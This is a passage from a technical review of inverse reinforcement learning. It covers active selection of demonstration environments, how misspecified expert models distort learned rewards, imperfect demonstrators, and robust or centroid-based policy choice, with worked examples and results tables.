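In the experiments, Villin and colleagues replace the largest ratio with log det(I + T), where T = H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2), so that the score depends on every direction. The selection step requires no extra policy training, because fitting the weights already produces the policies it uses.

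Suppose nine environments reveal only the first of two unknown weights, and a tenth reveals only the second. With 100 demonstrations, round-robin collects 90 about the first weight and 10 about the second. The active rule treats the nine equivalent environments as one and collects 50 about each. The largest remaining gain is then 1/50 instead of 1/10, so the bound on the worst loss is five times smaller.

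### The guarantee and the bias that remains

After the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments is at most of order

d* d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations per round, and d_U is the number of directions that the available environments reveal together. The quantity d* compares the noise in the demonstrations with the information they carry, and equals λd_U when the transitions and the starting state are fixed. The bound requires the warm-up to take up no more than half of the rounds, and m must not be too large, because many demonstrations from one environment can't make up for missing the others.

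The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The bound for round-robin has this number in place of d_U, so the active rule has the better guarantee only if there are more than d_U environments. In the experiments below, the reward has a separate weight for each state and action, and d_U is probably larger than the number of environments, so the difference in guarantees doesn't explain the gains.

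The required warm-up is also too long to carry out. With the experiments' horizon of 100 steps and temperature of 0.05, the condition for ending it requires more than ten million demonstrations even in the most favourable case. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and instead set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

If the learner uses the reward in an environment outside the available set, the loss has an additional term of order

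g⊥(P) B²,

where B is the largest size allowed for the weights and g⊥(P) is the curvature of the new environment in directions that no available environment reveals. This bias does not shrink with more demonstrations. For example, if a room is locked in every available environment, the expert can never show what it is worth. If the door is open in the new environment, the learner's guess about the room affects what the agent does. A better selection rule can't help, and the learner has to add an environment in which the expert can enter the room.

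### Tests on random environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 training environments with deterministic transitions and received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps, one per round. The experimenters then computed the transfer loss in 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions and recorded the largest loss. They built the training sets with a search that aimed for particular principal angles between the environments. In a "uniformly diverse" set, all pairs were meant to differ by about the same amount, while in an "arbitrarily diverse" set some environments were much more isolated than others. The table gives the worst-case loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

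| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the uniformly diverse sets, almost all of the improvement came from using several environments. Round-robin cut the loss by 83% compared with one fixed environment, and active selection cut round-robin's loss by only another 9%, since it chose the environments about equally often. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, round-robin did no better than a policy copied from a single environment, while active selection cut round-robin's loss by 36%. In these sets, active selection concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well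 to the others. Active selection is therefore most useful when some of the environments are largely redundant.

When all the training environments revealed the same information, choosing among them made no difference, and copying the expert's policy worked about as well as learning a reward.

The losses are much higher in the right-hand column, although the environments in those sets differ more. The mean second principal angle was about 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets and under 2° in the uniformly diverse ones, where the search target was 45°. The earlier result that wide angles help transfer assumes that every policy visits every state, which probably fails in these environments. The search changed environments mainly by redirecting transitions to the starting state, which can make other states unreachable. If a state is unreachable in every training environment, its reward stays unknown.

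The deadline also makes these tests less informative about shaping. With deterministic transitions and one starting state, demonstrations can't reveal a change to the reward that adds the same total to every 100-step path. A shaping term usually adds different totals to paths that end in different states, so demonstrations in a single environment can in principle reveal it, though only through where the paths end. Much of what they can never reveal is then likely to be the reward in states the expert can't reach in that environment. The advantage of several environments in these tests may come as much from covering more states as from resolving the shaping ambiguity.

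### What an unsolvable maze reveals

The second experiment used 49-cell grids with 100 different wall arrangements. The expert could move in four directions or wait, and received a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to bring the worst loss across the 100 mazes down to the level that round-robin reached with 100 demonstrations. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. These figures are for the mazes the learner could choose from, not for unseen ones.

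In about a third of the mazes, walls blocked the way to every goal, and the active rule often chose these. An entropy-regularised expert that can't reach any reward chooses evenly among its actions, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. If waiting in one of them earned even 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.05 the expert would wait there at least seven times as often as it would move in any one direction. A single demonstration in an open but unsolvable maze can therefore rule out rewards in many cells at once. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal, so its demonstration reveals little about the cells away from its route.

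Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that unsolvable mazes yield no information. This is nearly true if walls trap the agent where it starts. It is also true of an optimal expert without entropy regularisation, who may do anything when all its options are equally good. The value of an unsolvable maze therefore depends on the expert choosing at random among equally good options. A person might instead stand still or keep trying the blocked route, and the learner would mistake this habit for evidence of a reward.

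### Why the warm-up did not help

The theory needs the warm-up because a poor estimate of the weights gives poor estimates of the curvatures. But the active rule already favours directions in which it has no information, because the gain there is very large. So it covers them without a warm-up, as Villin and colleagues suggest. A round-robin warm-up also uses demonstrations on redundant environments, and one of 33 demonstrations is too short to visit all 100 mazes.

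Villin and colleagues varied the length of the warm-up on the arbitrarily diverse sets and measured the worst loss in the training environments. Using a third of the budget for the warm-up raised the loss by about 15%, and using half raised it by up to 30%. Using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it. A short warm-up therefore guards against bad early estimates without raising the loss much, but these tests didn't show any benefit from it.

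A learner that must choose all the demonstration environments in advance can compute the curvatures for a reward of zero, under which the expert takes each action with equal probability. This offline version was competitive on the random environments. In the mazes it did worse than round-robin, probably because the expert's routes there differ greatly from a random walk.

### Limits of the active method

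All of these tests use finite states and actions, rewards that are linear in known features, and simulated experts who follow the model exactly. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features and computing curvature only for the final layer's weights, but they have not tested this. The guarantee assumes fixed features, but these would change during training. The method also needs an optimal policy for every available environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

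The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the expert's temperature. Assuming the wrong temperature rescales the learned reward, and more demonstrations can't correct this error. The bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in 1/λ. The theory doesn't cover an expert that acts without any randomness. The learner can approximate one with a very low temperature, but the constants in the bounds then become much larger.

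Active selection also relies more heavily on the assumption that the expert has adapted to each environment. A driver who has used the same roads for years probably knows where they lead, but an operator who faces a new layout in every round may still be exploring it during the demonstration, especially since the rule selects layouts unlike the earlier ones. The experimenter can let the operator practise before recording, but this adds to the time each new environment takes and reduces the advantage of switching often.

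## Acting when the assumptions are doubtful or several rewards remain

More environments and more demonstrations can't correct a wrong model of the expert. The entropy-regularised model reduces the ambiguity in the reward to potential shaping, but demonstrations from a single environment can't refute it. By Theorem 1, every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a reward that fits it, even the policy of someone who acts from habit or at random. Testing the model requires a restriction on the reward or a second environment, because only then are there equations left over that the demonstrations can fail to satisfy. Even then, the restriction may be wrong rather than the model.

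### A wrong temperature

One error in the model is mostly harmless. Suppose that the expert's temperature is λ and the learner assumes cλ. By Theorem 1, the learner's feasible rewards are

cλ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] = c (λ log π(a|s) + w(s) − γE[w(s')]), where w = v/c.

Since v can be any function of the state, so can w. The learner's feasible set therefore contains the same rewards as the correct set, each multiplied by c. Multiplying a reward by c doesn't change how it ranks policies in any environment. An agent with an entropy bonus also behaves correctly if it plans with the same wrong temperature, because its behaviour depends only on f/λ.

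The scale of a learned reward matters once a designer adds a term in other units to it. In the two-state example, a learner who assumes λ = 2 and a state-only reward finds that state 1 is worth 2 instead of 1. After the swap, action 0 leads to state 1. Suppose this action now also has a cost of 1.5, which the designer subtracts from the learned reward. Each use of the action leads to one step in state 1, whose true value is 0.9 after discounting, so the agent should never take it. But that step is worth 1.8 under the learned reward, so an agent that maximises the learned reward minus the cost takes the action every time. Starting in state 0, its true total is −6, when it could have been 0. Capping the total cost instead of subtracting it would avoid this problem, because rescaling the reward doesn't change which policy is best among those that respect the cap.

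Some restrictions on the reward also specify its units. If the learner knows that an anchor action has a reward of zero, assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. But if the known reward is a wage of 5, the wage stays fixed while everything inferred from behaviour scales with the assumed temperature, so the result is no longer a multiple of the true reward.

### Errors that change more than the scale

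Skalse and Abate work out which errors a model of the expert tolerates. Under their main criterion, which is strict, a model tolerates an error only if every reward the learner might infer ranks all policies as the true reward does, whatever the true reward is. They prove that the entropy-regularised model meets this criterion when the temperature is wrong, even if it varies with the true reward, but not for any other error.

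Maximum-entropy IRL can fail even when the expert follows the most similar model, Boltzmann rationality, which Kleine Buening and colleagues assumed for small problems. A Boltzmann-rational expert computes Q as if all its later choices were optimal, so it places no value on having more options. Suppose action a leads to state x, action b leads to state y, and the task ends after one more action. In y, both actions give a reward of 0.5. In x, one action gives a reward of 0 and the other is so bad that nobody takes it. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert prefers b by 0.45.

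Suppose a learner uses the entropy-regularised model and is told, correctly, that only the second step gives any reward. It infers that the value of y is 0.5 higher than that of x. In the model, however, y's value includes an extra log 2, or 0.69, because y has two good options. The learner therefore infers that the reward in y is 0.19 lower than in x, when it is actually higher, and an agent that simply maximises the learned reward goes to x.

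An experimenter can test for this bonus by duplicating every option in a state that one action leads to. If the expert passes through that state only once, the log-odds of choosing that action would rise by γ log 2 under the entropy-regularised model, or about 0.62 at γ = 0.9, whatever the temperature. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, they would not change.

Under a weaker criterion, the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann-rational model is then robust to any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An entropy-regularised expert can fall outside this class, because it may prefer a slightly worse action that leaves it more choices later. The model of a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any misspecification under either criterion.

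The Boltzmann-rational model also determines rewards of the form f(s,a) up to shaping, so a learner that is unsure about the entropy bonus can avoid it without accepting a larger feasible set of rewards. The learner can fit both models and check whether the resulting agents behave differently in the new environment.

Neither model is robust to a wrong transition law or a wrong discount factor, even under the weaker criterion. An earlier section quantified the harm from a mismatched transition law. For the discount factor, suppose that action 1 in the two-state example carries a penalty of 1.2. The expert, with γ = 0.9, has log-odds of −0.3 for action 1 before the swap and −2.1 after it. A learner who observes both environments but assumes γ = 0.5 finds an exact solution, in which the penalty is 1.2 but state 1 is worth 1.8 instead of 1. The learner has no leftover equation that could reveal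 the error. If its agent later plans with γ = 0.9 in the original environment, action 1 appears to gain 0.42 per use but actually loses 0.3. An agent that starts in state 0 and always takes action 1 loses 3 in total.

These errors are likely when the expert is a person. Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research in which people discount hyperbolically, so that their impatience depends on how far away a reward is, and respond to risk in ways that an expected total can't capture. The theorems above require exact agreement for every possible true reward, so even a slight error counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate separately measure the size of the errors using the distance between rewards described earlier. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of the expert can cause large errors in the reward and that a more accurate model reduces them.

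### Actions that the expert never takes

An entropy-regularised expert takes every action with positive probability, because the entropy bonus rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, making it worthwhile to give even a bad action a tiny probability. Each action's probability therefore gives an equation for the reward. In their work on constrained experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show how the feasible set changes without this property.

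In a single state with two actions, worth 0 and 2, an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 takes the better action 88% of the time, and the learner can recover the difference of 2 from the log-odds. If the entropy bonus is replaced with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, the expert always takes the better action, as it would for any difference of 1 or more. The learner can then infer only that the difference is at least 1, so the worse action might be slightly worse or disastrous. Sparse Tsallis entropy, which some researchers use because it produces policies that give only a few actions nonzero probability, has the same drawback.

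A safety limit has a similar effect on an entropy-regularised expert. If a rule allows the better action at most 75% of the time, the expert takes it exactly 75% of the time. The log-odds are then 1.10, which is consistent with any difference of 1.10 or more. A learner who doesn't know about the rule concludes that the difference is exactly 1.10, so its feasible set doesn't contain the true reward.

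Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the general form of the feasible set. A reward in the set stays in it if one adds shaping terms, adds any non-negative multiple of the cost behind each limit the expert has reached, or lowers the reward of any action the expert never takes by any amount. For an entropy-regularised expert with known limits, restricting the reward to known features can still remove the ambiguity. The learner repeats the earlier overlap test with the costs added to the shaping terms. If the overlap contains only zero and the true reward is a combination of the features, the learner identifies the reward exactly.

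### Demonstrators with gaps in their knowledge

In the entropy-regularised model, mistakes are random and become rarer as they become more costly. An operator who doesn't know about a shortcut makes the same costly mistake every time, and the model takes this as evidence that the shortcut is unpleasant. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the model of the expert's randomness and ask only for a limit on how bad each demonstrator is. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied deadlines.)

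For each demonstrator, the learner sets an upper bound on the shortfall, which is how much less discounted reward per step the demonstrator collects than the best policy would. A reward f stays in the feasible set if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within that demonstrator's bound. The learner can check this without searching through policies by introducing a function v with v(s) ≥ f(s,a) + γE[v(s')] for every action, which makes v at least as large as the best achievable value. All the conditions are then linear in f and v together, so linear programming can find a reward that meets them. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

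Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that this set comes close to the one an optimal expert would give if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. They also give a condition that doesn't require a good demonstrator, which is that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound is tight enough to exclude it. Two operators who each know a different shortcut can therefore reveal more together than either could alone.

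The main test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that shorten the route, where each demonstrator knew only one portal. Error was measured by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum-entropy baseline that pooled all the data. When the number of portals the demonstrators knew was increased instead, up to all 20, the shortfall reached 0.002 for the new method and 0.330 for the baseline. In a language-model test with five arithmetic tools and demonstrators who each knew one tool, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, against 32% for the baseline.

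The grid measure is less demanding than it seems, because a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero: every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues avoid constant rewards by choosing the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy, but they don't test whether the chosen reward works under a new transition law.

Replacing the entropy model with a bound also discards information. In the two-state example, scaled so that the four rewards sum to 1, the true reward is 0.5 for each action in state 1, and the expert's shortfall from state 0 is 0.130. A learner who sets the bound at exactly 0.130 must also accept a reward of 0.35 for each action in state 0 and 0.15 for each action in state 1, for which the shortfall is 0.128. This reward wrongly makes state 0 the better state. The entropy-regularised model would exclude it, because an entropy-regularised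 expert with this reward would favour state 0.

Bounds that are too small can exclude the true reward, and bounds that are too large exclude almost nothing. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

### Choosing a policy when many rewards remain

Sometimes the learner must act without a second environment to learn from or a restriction on the reward that it can justify. It then usually plans with whichever fitting reward the algorithm returns. This works if that reward is close enough to the true one, but the method does nothing to make that likely and gives no estimate of the possible loss.

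*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. This worst-case loss also measures how little the demonstrations reveal about the task at hand. If it is too high, the learner needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

The calculation is hard in general because finding the worst reward for one candidate policy means maximising the gap between the best achievable value and that policy's value. The gap is a convex function of the reward, since the best achievable value is a maximum over policies, and a convex function can have a huge number of local maxima to compare. One direct method solves a linear program for each deterministic policy that might be optimal. A grid with 36 cells and 4 actions has 4³⁶ such policies, or about 5 × 10²¹.

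Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, therefore solves the simpler problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that any feasible reward allows, and returns the midpoint. Both searches are convex problems, and the time and data they need grow only polynomially with problem size. In a small driving example, the feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint of 0.20 could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas the difference under an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough to determine which policy was better, and a single fitted reward would not have shown this.

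Minimising the average loss is much easier. The learner assigns a weight to each feasible reward and chooses the policy with the lowest weighted loss. As in environment design, this policy is optimal for the weighted average of the rewards, so the learner has to plan only once. The hard part is choosing the weights.

### Which average?

The feasible set is unbounded, so the learner can't weight all of it equally. A common choice is to give equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1, a cube with one dimension per state-action pair. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this apparently neutral choice favours some policies before the learner has seen any data.

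In their example for an optimal expert, action 1 in state 1 stays there and action 2 moves to state 2, which no action can leave. As γ approaches 1, staying is optimal only if its reward exceeds both rewards in state 2. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same range, staying is optimal a third of the time, so drawing rewards from the cube makes leaving optimal twice as often as staying. The policy that stays in state 1 and prefers action 1 in state 2 gets a weight of 1/6, rather than the 1/4 it would get if all four deterministic policies were weighted equally.

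The cube also contains a larger set of feasible rewards for some policies of an entropy-regularised expert than for others. With one state, two actions and λ = 1, the feasible rewards form a line. The part of this line inside the cube, measured along one action's reward, has length 2 if the expert chooses both actions equally often, but 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.31 if it chooses one action twice as often as the other.

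This isn't obviously a fault. If someone's likes and dislikes were independent draws, a place with more options would be more likely to contain the best one. Lazzati and Metelli assume no knowledge of the expert, so they want to weight all policies equally. They do this by bounding the value function V and the difference Q − V instead of the reward. If the bound on Q − V is loose enough, every policy has the same box of functions v by Theorem 1, and therefore the same volume of rewards that fit it.

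The box is centred on zero, so v averages to zero, and so do the shaping terms. The average reward, or centroid, is therefore the log-policy reward, λ log π(a|s). For an optimal expert, the corresponding centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there, up to scale and a constant.

The learner can estimate these centroids from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition law. For the entropy-regularised expert, the number of trajectories sufficient for the guarantee scales inversely with the lowest action probability and with the square of the permitted error.

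The centroid is therefore the reward that did worse than random in the two-state example. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu and colleagues had already shown its risks in new environments, but defend it as the choice that minimises average error when no further assumptions are available. However, treating all policies equally doesn't determine this reward. Once the learner knows the expert's policy, only the weights within that policy's feasible set matter, and these depend on where the box is centred. A box centred on any other function c(s) also treats all policies equally, and its centroid is the feasible reward with v = c, so every reward in the feasible set is the centroid of some such box.

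Lazzati and Metelli keep the centre at zero to resemble the cube. They describe their weights as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the expert. The weights also depend on the demonstration environment, which would be odd for a belief about what someone wants.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations confirm what the formula suggests. On a 10 × 10 grid, the expert could move in four directions or stay put, and in the new environment every move went in the opposite direction. An agent that planned with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions, even though these now led the other way. It behaved much like a policy built to match the expert's visits to each state and action as closely as possible. The main difference was that the centroid treated all the states the expert had visited as equally important. The simulations don't measure the loss from this behaviour under a true reward.

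Without an entropy bonus, an agent with the log-policy reward also prefers states where the expert was decisive, whether or not those states are good. The expert may not share this preference. It arises because the expert's favourite action earns close to zero where the expert was decisive and a more negative reward where the expert was undecided.

### The three choices in the two-state example

In the swapped two-state environment, feasible rewards again differ only in d = v(1) − v(0), apart from a constant. The true reward has d = 1. Suppose the learner knows only that every reward lies between −1 and 1, which limits d to between −0.58 and 1.53. As in Lazzati and Metelli's work, the loss counts only reward, and the agent gets no entropy bonus.

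Taking action 1 instead of action 0 then gains 0.9 − 1.8d per step, and repeating the wrong choice at every step loses ten times the size of that difference over the discounted future. An agent should take action 1 if d is below 0.5 and action 0 if it is above. The table shows what each method does and how much reward it loses.

| Choice | Chance of action 1 | Loss under the true reward | Average loss over the cube | Largest loss over the cube |
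|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fitting reward with d = 0.45 | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| A fitting reward with d = 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | 0.51 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Smallest average loss, cube | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Centroid (log-policy reward) | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |

If we use an arbitrary reward that fits the data, the outcome depends on which one the algorithm returns. The standard procedure, when started from zero, returns the reward with d = 0.45, which fails completely here.

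The worst-case policy halves the largest loss by choosing almost at random. This caution is justified because the bounded set contains rewards that strongly favour each action. However, the method treats the most extreme permitted rewards the same as the plausible ones. Widening the bounds to −10 and 10 leaves the policy almost unchanged but raises its largest loss to 95. Without any bounds, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them.

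Under the cube's weights, d averages 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5. The average-loss method therefore commits fully to action 1, although its advantage in average loss is only 0.6. Using the centroid, where d = 0, also leads to action 1, by a wider margin. A learner who thought that the reward probably depends little on the action would give more weight to values of d near 1 and choose action 0. This assumption is a softer version of the state-only restriction and needs the same kind of evidence.

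The choice of method doesn't always matter. If each action keeps its old effect with probability 1 − q, the gain from action 1 becomes 0.9 − 1.8qd. With rewards between −1 and 1, this gain is positive for every feasible reward as long as q is below 0.33, so all the methods choose action 1 and none of them loses anything. With rewards between −10 and 10, the methods are only sure to agree if q is below 0.045. The learner therefore needs outside evidence about how large the expert's rewards can be before it can rely on this agreement.
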